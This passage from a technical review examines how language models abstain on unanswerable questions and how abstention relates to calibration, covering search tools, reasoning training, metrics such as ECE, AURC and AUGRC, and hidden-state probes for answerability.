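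The two versions of Qwen3-235B are easier to compare because their accuracy on the reasoning problems was similar, at 78.9% and 80.0%. They may still have failed different problems, but this is unlikely to explain the fall from 84.8 to 0.0.

### What search tools change

A search tool can supply facts that a model doesn't know, but not details that only the user has or the winner of a match that hasn't been played. Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without search on OverSearchQA, a set of 1,188 questions divided about equally between answerable and unanswerable. They chose answerable questions similar in length and meaning to the unanswerable ones. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" has a false premise, while "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" has an answer.

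With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, while abstention on the unanswerable ones fell 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these as relative changes, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss.

Much of the drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5% with search. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, while their accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.7%. For most of these models, the gain in accuracy outweighs the drop in abstention unless wrong answers to unanswerable questions are especially harmful.

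Search results may discourage abstention because people write more about what they know than about what nobody knows. Xie and colleagues used a language model to sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there was none. The models abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when all the documents suggested there was none. But only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested there was no answer.

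This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the documents, because questions that lead only to warnings may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial warnings per question to the search collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the search tool may have ranked the warnings too low to reach the models. Putting examples of good abstentions in the prompt worked better, raising average abstention across six models from 50.2% to 63.4% while their accuracy fell by less than two points.

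### Does reasoning training harm abstention?

Errors by the judge could in principle explain the fall that Kirichenko and colleagues found. Their validation figures imply that the judge catches 83% of abstentions and wrongly flags about 9% of definite answers. If a model really abstains on a share a of the unanswerable questions, its measured recall is then

0.83a + 0.09(1 − a) = 0.09 + 0.74a.

These errors shrink the differences between models, so a measured fall of 24 points would correspond to a real fall of about 32 points. For the judge's errors to explain the whole fall, the judge would have to detect only about 53% of the abstentions by reasoning models. This is unlikely, but the validation sample can't rule it out because it contained no replies from reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues released overall scores but not the label for each reply, so checking this would require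 new replies or access to the originals.

The response format more plausibly explains part of the fall. Kirichenko and colleagues added the words "Final Answer" after the reasoning of both DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, which encourages a definite answer. The judge normally saw only the text after those words, so caveats in the reasoning didn't count. When the judge also saw the reasoning, recall rose but precision fell. The models had often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then answered anyway. Users who see only the final answer would miss that doubt, but recall measured on that answer alone understates how often the models detected a problem.

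*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) later compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six models, letting them finish in their own way. The study used a different judge and a prompt that invited abstention. Its questions came from AbstentionBench and from school mathematics problems with one missing value. The ordinary models were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly, and the reverse was true of the reasoning models.

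In this comparison's main statistical test, the gap between answering and abstaining was larger in the reasoning models. Better answers would widen that gap even if abstention stayed the same, so this result alone doesn't prove that abstention got worse.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than the 83 people in their analysis. The people's task was easier in one respect, because they chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before writing anything, while the models had to express the same judgement in free text.

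A strict format can also make a reasoning model look worse than it is. On the reasoning part of UA-Bench, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B got 35.5% of the answerable problems right, while the ordinary version got 72.3%. That is surprising for a model trained to solve hard problems, but it may have run out of space before filling in the box. The program would usually count an unfinished reply as an answer.

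The effect of thinking also depends on the type of question. It stopped Qwen3-235B from abstaining on hard mathematics problems it could not solve, but hardly affected how well the model recognized unanswerable questions. On OverSearchQA without search, the ordinary version abstained on 52.8% of unanswerable questions and the thinking version on 53.3%. On those with missing context, the thinking version did better, at 31.9% compared with 24.2%. The two versions also had similar data-uncertainty scores on UA-Bench.

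Asking a model to reason can even help if the prompt directs it to the evidence. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a prompt to consider what evidence was present and what was missing gave the best single-model result on one set of image questions, with the model abstaining on 62.8% of the unanswerable ones. But in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tested models on questions about a robot's surroundings, prompts to think first helped the smallest models slightly and made models with 8 to 32 billion parameters worse at abstaining.

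Ren and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training data can harm performance on unanswerable problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 by reinforcement learning on answerable problems only. Its accuracy on the reasoning part of UA-Bench hardly changed, but its data-uncertainty score there fell from 68.6 to 21.4. These scores imply that the model correctly labelled at least 52% of the unanswerable problems before this training and at most 24% after it. Their full training method, which also rewards correct uncertainty labels, left the score almost unchanged at 68.5. All three versions of the model were tested with the same format and the same method of detecting abstention, so neither can explain the difference.

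On knowledge questions, the data-uncertainty score of the model trained only on answerable problems rose slightly, from 67.6 to 69.6, but its model-uncertainty score fell from 7.6 to 1.7.

AbstentionBench offers weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 were trained to imitate other models' reasoning, not rewarded for right answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 models before and after a stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following. Recall fell by two points in the 8-billion-parameter model and one point in the 70-billion-parameter one.

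Reinforcement learning can also improve abstention if it rewards the right behaviour. Gu and colleagues trained a thinking version of Qwen3 on problems, some of which had missing premises, and its abstention rate on underspecified questions rose from 21.1% to 63.6%. The trained model identified the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so it still sometimes identified a gap and answered anyway. Requiring the model to classify a question as answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it nearly eliminated such answers.

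Such gains may partly come from learning how unanswerable questions tend to be worded. In the robot study, models trained to abstain had high precision and recall, but their scores barely changed without the images. A simple classifier that used only the wording of the questions did just as well.

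## How testing abstention differs from testing calibration

A test of abstention examines which questions a system answers, while a test of calibration examines whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of AI models that classify medical conditions, calls calibration a core requirement for good abstention, but *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that selective prediction does not strictly depend on it. The disagreement comes mostly from differences in the task. A system that has to answer the 60% of questions it is most likely to get right only needs to rank its answers by that likelihood, but one that has to answer whenever it is at least 75% sure needs accurate probabilities.

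### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

The statistician Philip Dawid (1982) explained calibration with a weather forecaster, an example that Kalai and colleagues repeat. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. For a system that answers questions with confidence s, the condition is

P(the answer is right | s = t) = t, for every t.

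Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system is from meeting this condition. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Zero is the best possible value.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the system uses a limited number of confidence levels, the score splits exactly into three parts:

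Brier = Σ (n_k / n)(s_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

In this formula, s_k is a confidence level, a_k is the accuracy at that level and a is the overall accuracy. The first sum measures miscalibration. The second sum, which lowers the score, measures discrimination, or how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. The last term depends only on overall accuracy.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 99% to its 60 right answers and 90% to its 40 wrong ones.

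Model A's ECE is 0 because its confidence matches its accuracy. Model B's is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.366. But Model A's confidence is useless for choosing which questions to answer, while a 95% threshold on Model B's confidence would remove all of its errors and keep all of its right answers. So neither calibration nor good selection implies the other.

Model A also has the lower, and so better, Brier score. The score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus outcome uncertainty, which is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for Model A and 0.324 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.324 for Model B. Model B's discrimination is as high as it can be for a model with 60% accuracy, but its miscalibration is larger.

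A system can get an ECE of 0 even if its reported confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) describes ECE as a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, which means that honest probabilities get the best score but other reports can too. If Model B had 60% accuracy and could identify exactly which answers were right, it would get an ECE of 0 by reporting either 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, or 60% for every answer. Its Brier score would be 0 for the honest probabilities and 0.24 for the constant 60%.

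Kalai and colleagues use "calibration" in a different sense in the lower bound on errors that they proved. They compare the total probability a model gives to the responses it considers likely with how often those responses occur in its training text. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly miscalibrated in this sense, because its training text contains many other responses.

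### Areas under the risk-coverage curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. Model A can only choose at random which questions to answer, so its risk stays at 40% and its AURC is 0.40. Model B makes no errors until it has answered 60% of the questions, and its AURC is 0.10.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If the system ranks N answers from most to least confident, an error at rank k adds

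(1/N) · (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N)

to the AURC. In a test with ten questions, an error on the most confident answer adds 0.29 and an error on the least confident one adds only 0.01. As a result, a system can be less accurate and worse at ordering its answers but still have the better AURC. The table shows an invented example. AUROC here is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

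| System | Ranks of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| D | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The last column is the replacement that Traub and colleagues proposed, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Generalized risk divides the number of wrong answers given by the number of all questions, not by the number answered. An error at rank 1 then adds 0.10 and an error at rank 10 adds 0.01, with equal steps in between. On a large test with accuracy a,

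AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

This measure always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. It is 0.20 for Model A and 0.08 for Model B.

The flaw affects real comparisons. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found that AURC ranked one confidence method above another that had better accuracy and better ordering. The cause was a handful of the better method's 446 errors, which it made with high confidence on ambiguous or mislabelled images. AURC can therefore magnify mistakes in an answer key. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six image datasets.

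Extra weight on confident errors is sometimes justified. A hospital that would use only the most confident tenth of a system's answers has good reason to care about errors among those answers. For a decision like this, Traub and colleagues recommend reporting the selective risk at the threshold the hospital would use.

AURC and AUGRC also depend heavily on accuracy. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and assigns 90% confidence to every answer has an AURC of 0.10, the same as Model B, and a better AUGRC than Model B, at 0.05. Yet it is no better than Model A at choosing which questions to answer.

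### What recalibration can change

A developer can recalibrate a model by using labelled questions to convert its confidence scores into more accurate probabilities. Converting 99% to 100% and 90% to 0% would reduce Model B's ECE to 0. Its selective risk at each level of coverage would stay the same, because any conversion that always gives higher probabilities to higher scores keeps the answers in the same order. Model A gives every answer the same score, so no conversion can help it choose which questions to answer.

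Some recalibration methods make selection worse. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the accuracy of that bin. If one bin covers 90% to 100%, Model B's score will become 60% on every question, the same as Model A's. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) advises against histogram binning for this reason.

Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, can slightly change how questions rank by confidence. It raises every option's probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% on one question, and 48%, 26% and 26% on another. It is more confident in its top answer to the first question. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them raises the top answer to 51% on the first question and 63% on the second, which reverses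 the order.

This may be why earlier studies disagreed about whether recalibration helps selection. Rabanser and Papernot tested three image classifiers and found that temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but had little effect on selection. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks improved selection the most, because it changed which images had high confidence. The tests did not include large language models, but the argument about order applies to any confidence score.

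### Where calibration matters

A model can apply a stated threshold directly only if its confidence is calibrated. The table shows the two models' average scores under the penalties from Kalai and colleagues. Each model answers when its confidence is above the threshold.

| Stated threshold | Penalty | Model A | Model B | Model B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
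| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.60 |

At a threshold of 0.75, Model A correctly abstains on every question. Model B answers every question because it gives even its wrong answers 90% confidence. Its confidence scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but it can't use them to decide when to abstain without the information that its answers at 90% confidence are always wrong.

A calibrated model that follows the stated threshold cannot score below zero on average, because at each confidence level where it answers, it is right often enough to offset the penalty for wrong answers. The four frontier models that scored below zero on SimpleQA at high thresholds were therefore miscalibrated, failed to follow the threshold, or both.

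Calibration also matters to users who need the probability itself, such as an insurer setting a price. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) proposes that a system should abstain when its stated confidence is likely to be inaccurate. Suppose a system gives 60% confidence on 50 questions and gets 30 right, and gives 95% confidence on another 50 and gets 40 right. An ordinary threshold would keep the answers with 95% confidence, which are 80% accurate. A system that selects for calibration would keep the answers with 60% confidence, because 60% of them are correct. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) notes that selecting for calibration can lower accuracy in this way, and treats it as a separate goal from accuracy.

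### Adding questions without an answer

Suppose an evaluator adds 50 unanswerable questions to Model A's test. The model gives each one a definite answer with its usual 60% confidence, and the evaluator marks all 50 wrong. Model A is now right on 60 of 150 questions, or 40%, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.2. Removing the new questions would return the ECE to 0 without any change to the model.

Calibration is therefore a property of a model on a particular set of questions. If a model is calibrated on answerable questions and is equally confident on unanswerable ones, adding them gives it an ECE of

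ECE = u · s̄,

where u is the share of unanswerable questions and s̄ is the average confidence. For Model A this is ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.2. A standard question-answering test tries to have u = 0, so a good ECE on it says nothing about whether the model's confidence falls when a question has no answer.

Unanswerable questions can raise selective risk and make a model look worse at ranking its answers by confidence. If Model B answered the 50 new questions with 99% confidence, its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.72.

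Abstention can change which answers are used to measure calibration. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) calculates ECE at each threshold over only the answers that the system gives. On the original 100 questions, this would cut Model B's ECE from 0.366 to 0.01 at a threshold of 95%, because the model withholds its badly calibrated answers. The lower figure is useful to someone who sees only the accepted answers, but it is not comparable with an ECE for all the questions.

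Faulty answer keys have a similar effect to unanswerable questions. If 18% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly with 100% confidence will have an ECE of 0.18 and look overconfident.

Recalibrating on the mixed test would not solve the problem. If Model A assigned 40% confidence to all 150 questions, its ECE would return to 0, but it would be too cautious on the answerable questions and far too confident on the others. Multicalibration, a stricter standard, requires a model to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. If these subgroups included answerable and unanswerable questions, Model A would have to assign 60% to the former and 0% to the latter, which it could do only by distinguishing them. Rabanser and Papernot describe a related result by Gollakota and colleagues (2025), that strong multicalibration is equivalent to being able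 to predict one's own errors accurately. Calibration within fine enough subgroups therefore requires good discrimination, unlike overall calibration.

### What counts as correct

A confidence score has to be the probability of a specific event. For an answerable question, that event is usually that the answer matches the key. An unanswerable question has no correct answer to match, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a correct reply.

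Suppose the 50 new questions all have false premises, and Model A corrects each premise with 60% confidence. Its ECE depends on how the evaluator treats the corrections:

| Treatment of the corrections | Right answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Right, as in FreshQA | 110 of 150 | 0.13 |
| Wrong, because they match nothing in the key | 60 of 150 | 0.20 |
| Abstentions, left out of the calculation | 60 of 100 | 0 |

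The same replies make Model A look underconfident, overconfident or perfectly calibrated, depending on how the evaluator treats abstentions. A published expected calibration error (ECE) is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says how they treated them.

A model's confidence in an abstention is ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies what it refers to. If a model says "I don't know" with 95% confidence, it may be 95% sure that the question has no answer, or 95% sure that it can't find the answer. An evaluator could check the first against the question's answerability label, and the second by making the model guess.

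If a benchmark marks every definite answer to an unanswerable question as wrong, the only calibrated confidence in such an answer is 0. This is reasonable when the question has a false premise, such as asking what year Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*, but not when it is an open mathematical problem. A model with a 30% chance of having found a valid proof should report 30% confidence, but a benchmark with no way to check the proof would score this as overconfidence.

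### Better answers or better abstention?

Accuracy can distort comparisons between systems that abstain, because training a model to abstain can also improve its answers. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects for TruthRL, which gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

They started with the errors that the original model makes when it answers everything. Training can remove some of these by correcting answers, and abstention can remove others by withholding them. At coverage c, the selective risk is therefore

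r(c) = r₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) · G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate. G_ans is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have answered wrongly. When two systems start from the same model and have the same coverage, any difference in their risk must come from G_ans or G_dis.

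The next table applies this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA. The original model got about 40% of the questions wrong, and TruthRL answered 72.7% of all the questions. The other rows keep the original answers and use a threshold to reach the same coverage. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question ten more times. The last two risks come from the formula.

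| System | G_ans | G_dis | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 6.1% | 86.2% | 16.2% |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 0 | 86.8% | 22.1% |
| Threshold on P(True) | 0 | 75.4% | 26.4% |
| Threshold on the average log-probability of the answer | 0 | 43.8% | 38.3% |

TruthRL beats the weakest confidence score by 22 percentage points, about 16 of which come from better abstention. It beats semantic entropy by 5.9 points, all from better answers. Comparing TruthRL only with the weakest score would wrongly suggest that a model must learn abstention in training to do it well. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, TruthRL's G_ans averaged 5.1%.

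G_dis is limited because it depends on how the original model would have answered. If the model learned an answer in training but withheld it, the formula still counts this as a good abstention.

Evaluators can also separate the effects of accuracy and ranking on AURC by holding the answers fixed. They collect one answer to every question from a single model and rank those answers by different confidence scores. Accuracy is the same for every score, so any difference in AURC comes from the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues did this with four scores, a higher AUROC generally went with a lower AURC. The method doesn't work directly for a model that has learned to abstain, because it leaves some questions unanswered. An evaluator would first have to ask for a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did in their tests of prompts.

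If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, training for accuracy alone and adding a threshold afterwards should do about as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether its answer is right. With the threshold set to match TruthRL's coverage, average risk was 31.5% for the original models and 26.0% for the models trained for accuracy, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL. Across three versions of TruthRL, the accuracy-trained models had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and their risk was 1.5 points lower on average. That average difference came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, while TruthRL did slightly better on the other two models. The results suggest that the two approaches perform about equally well.

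Training for accuracy also lowered AURC in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score, in many cases even though AUROC got worse. In those cases, the models became worse at ranking their answers by confidence, but their accuracy improved enough to lower AURC anyway. Anyone who looked only at AURC could have mistaken the drop for better abstention.

Two other training methods, R-Tuning and UCPO, had higher average risk than thresholds on the original models' answers at the same coverage. For example, average risk was 29.0% with R-Tuning and 23.6% with a semantic entropy threshold. Feng and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in image classification, where the gains of methods that learned to reject inputs came from a better classifier.

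The language models in these comparisons had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues graded every answer against a reference answer and counted a reply that called the question unanswerable as an abstention. Their results therefore show how well the systems avoid wrong answers, but not whether training helps a model recognise unanswerable questions.

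## Whether one confidence score can detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions

A single threshold can block both wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions only if the confidence score is low in both cases. Researchers have proposed several scores, some based on the model's answer and others on the question alone.

### Candidate signals

The confidence score that takes the least computation is the likelihood of the answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each a probability. Evaluators usually average the logarithms of these probabilities. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the average corresponds to a probability of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 per token. The likelihood can be low just because there are many ways to phrase the same answer.

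Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings. The method of Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ p_m log₂ p_m,

where p_m is the share of answers in group m. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 1 bit. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers. It can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If a model always replied "1876" when asked when Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*, its semantic entropy would be zero.

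In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many cases of a model repeating the same wrong answer to answerable questions too. On TriviaQA, many of Qwen3-4B's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy near zero, so no entropy threshold could separate them.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then estimate P(True), the probability that it was correct. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. P(IK) partly carried over to new tasks but was poorly calibrated on them. A low P(IK) could mean that the model lacks the answer or that no answer exists.

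The last option is to train a classifier, often called a probe, on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes while processing text. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the results. Depending on its training labels, a probe can predict whether an answer will be right or whether a question is answerable.

### Five models and three states

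Wagner asked five models up to 300 SelfAware questions each, half of them unanswerable, to see which signals separate right answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Wagner measured answer confidence from the model's output, using the average log-probability of the answer and the entropy of the first token's probabilities. The hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

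Wagner trained linear classifiers for two tasks, separating right from wrong answers and separating answerable from unanswerable questions. For each task, one classifier used the confidence measures and another used the hidden states. The table shows their AUROC on held-out questions. The last row is calculated from each model's accuracy.

| Measure | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
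|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 28% | 30% | 35% | 42% | 37% |
| Confidence, right or wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, right or wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Confidence, answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Perfect predictor of right answers, answerable or not | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

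Confidence was a poor guide to answerability in every model, while the hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly. Wagner concludes that a threshold on ordinary confidence does not capture whether a question is answerable.

The low figures for confidence partly reflect how the test defines success. An answerable question counts as answerable even if the model gets it wrong, so a score does well only if it is higher for wrong answers than for unanswerable questions. A system that abstains on both doesn't need this. Suppose a score is 1 for every right answer and 0 for everything else. It would be ideal for deciding when to abstain, but if the model's accuracy is q, its AUROC for answerability would be only

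q · 1 + (1 − q) · ½ = (1 + q) / 2.

For Qwen2.5 3B this is 0.65, barely above the 0.62 that its actual confidence achieved.

The average scores also show that confidence can help models abstain on both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. On a standardised scale, Gemma's average confidence was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. A threshold near 0.4 would tend to reject the last two, although the individual scores overlap. In all five models, average confidence was higher for right answers than for unanswerable questions. However, confidence could not distinguish wrong answers from unanswerable questions.

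The hidden-state classifier had the opposite weakness, scoring wrong answers almost as high as right ones. Its average scores for Gemma were 0.90 for right answers, 0.86 for wrong answers and −0.90 for unanswerable questions, possibly because its training labels put right and wrong answers in the same class. Wagner therefore trained another version without any wrongly answered questions. This version still scored wrongly answered questions much more like correctly answered ones than unanswerable ones, and it separated them from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

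### What the controls take away

Much of the hidden-state result on SelfAware could come from differences in wording, since a bag-of-words classifier reached 0.87 on the same task. Wagner's test on CREPE is a better measure of how well the methods detect false premises, because both classes are questions from the same forum. The table shows the range across the five models.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
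|---|---|---|
| Classifier on answer confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(IK), from a prompt | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| P(True), from a prompt | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | Not tested | 0.43–0.67 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Classifier on hidden states, trained on SelfAware | Same test | 0.65–0.70 |

Hidden states kept their advantage on CREPE but were no longer nearly perfect. The classifier's AUROC was 0.71, which means it ranks a sound question and a false-premise question in the wrong order in 29% of pairs. The classifier trained on SelfAware did almost as well on CREPE as the one trained on CREPE, which suggests that the two kinds of unanswerable question have something in common in the hidden states.

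These comparisons also favour the hidden-state classifier because it had thousands of inputs and labelled examples to learn from, while the confidence classifier had only two inputs and the prompts used no training. Wagner also didn't test semantic entropy.

Another measure of a model's output can detect unanswerable questions much better than the likelihood of its answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more strongly a model favoured its best first token for an answer than its best first token for an abstention. Across ten models and three benchmarks, this margin had an average AUROC of 0.81 for answerability. But the margin still favoured answering for 27% of unanswerable questions, so the models' outputs contained information about answerability that their replies often didn't reflect.

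Wagner tested whether a hidden-state classifier could improve those replies. When prompted to point out false assumptions, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of the false premises in a CREPE sample, but also 57% of the sound questions. Using that prompt only for the 35% of questions that the classifier ranked as most suspicious reduced these figures to 42% and 14%. Because the sample had equal numbers of sound and false-premise questions, the share of challenges aimed at false premises rose from 56% to 75%, although Wagner describes the precision as roughly tripling.

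### From hidden states to replies

Earlier work had found information about answerability in hidden states. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on questions with accompanying passages. Linear classifiers trained on 800 examples detected unanswerable questions with F1 scores from 75.5 to 90.4, even when the prompt didn't mention that a question might have no answer.

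When the prompt didn't mention unanswerable questions, Flan-UL2's replies scored 46.3 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 90.4 for the classifier. Adding that hint raised the replies' score to 92.3, so for this model and dataset a better prompt was as useful as the classifier. On MuSiQue, where answers require several facts, the hint raised the score from 6.8 to 67.3, still below the classifier's 78.3.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a simpler linear method. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones:

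v = mean(h | unanswerable) − mean(h | answerable).

The result, v, is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a question's score is how far its hidden state h lies along v. On new reading datasets, recall of unanswerable questions fell by an average of 7.4% for this method and 30.2% for a trained classifier. Wagner also found the method slightly better than a classifier on CREPE, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78.

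Lavi and colleagues then added the direction v to the models' hidden state. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. This shows that v affects abstention, but not that it represents answerability alone, especially since the researchers had chosen it partly for how strongly it made the models write "unanswerable".

Reasoning models can also answer a question when their hidden states indicate that it is unanswerable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of five reasoning models working on mathematics problems, some of them faulty. The classifiers became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and most were right over 80% of the time by the end.

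Liu and colleagues also interrupted the models while they reasoned about faulty problems. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept reasoning until it ran out of space, it correctly abstained at some interruption. This is weaker evidence that the model had recognised the fault, because each interruption gave it another chance to abstain. The models could often explain the fault as well, but the prompt had told them there was one.

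The title's claim that the models "err knowingly" goes further than the evidence, because a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use. Still, by monitoring hidden states and intervening during reasoning, Liu and colleagues used this information to raise one 8-billion-parameter model's abstention rate on faulty problems from 16.9% to 60.9%. Its accuracy on sound problems fell by only about one percentage point.

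### Separate thresholds

Wagner proposes answering only when both an answerability score and a confidence score are above their thresholds. The policy has separate limits for two rates:

R_U = P(answer | unanswerable) ≤ 0.15

R_W = P(answer | the answer would be wrong) ≤ 0.50.

Within these limits, the aim is to give as many of the model's right answers as possible. Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions, checked the limits on a second and measured coverage on a third. The check on the second set has to allow for chance. For example, if a policy answers none of 41 unanswerable questions, its true rate of answering them could still be as high as 7%, because a policy with that rate would answer none of the 41 about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.07)^41 ≈ 0.05). Wagner certified a policy only if the upper bounds on both rates were within their limits. Each bound has a 5% chance of being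 too low, so both hold with at least 90% probability.

The table shows the share of right answers each policy kept on the third set. A tick means that Wagner certified the policy.

| Policy | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 12% ✓ | 38% | 27% ✓ | 31% ✓ | 41% |
| Answerability threshold | 50% | 12% | 55% ✓ | 44% ✓ | 35% ✓ |
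| Both thresholds | 62% | 75% | 100% | 75% ✓ | 47% ✓ |
| One learned combination | 88% ✓ | 75% | 73% | 81% ✓ | 47% |
| Right answers in the test set | 8 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 17 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, using thresholds on both confidence and a second score kept 75% of right answers, compared with 31% for confidence alone. When confidence is used alone, its threshold has to be strict because it must exclude both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. If the second score excludes most unanswerable questions, the confidence threshold can be lower.

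These percentages are 12 and 5 of only 16 right answers. When Wagner repeated the process with 100 random splits of the Llama data, the two-threshold policy passed certification in 68 and kept an average of 59% of right answers. In the main test, it passed on only two of the five models, fewer than either single threshold did. Wagner calls it the only policy to pass at 14 billion parameters, but the paper's detailed results show that the answerability threshold also passed, with lower coverage.

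The limit of 0.50 on wrong answers is also loose. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B receives only answerable questions and would get 42% right if it answered them all. If the policy lets through 75% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, 48% of the answers it lets through will be wrong. Llama did better on the certification questions, where the policy let through 3 of 18 wrong answers, but the sample was too small to certify a much lower limit.

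Questions with false premises were harder to exclude. On CREPE, Wagner certified that four of the five models would answer at most 15% of these questions, but those models then answered only 9% to 25% of the questions without false premises.

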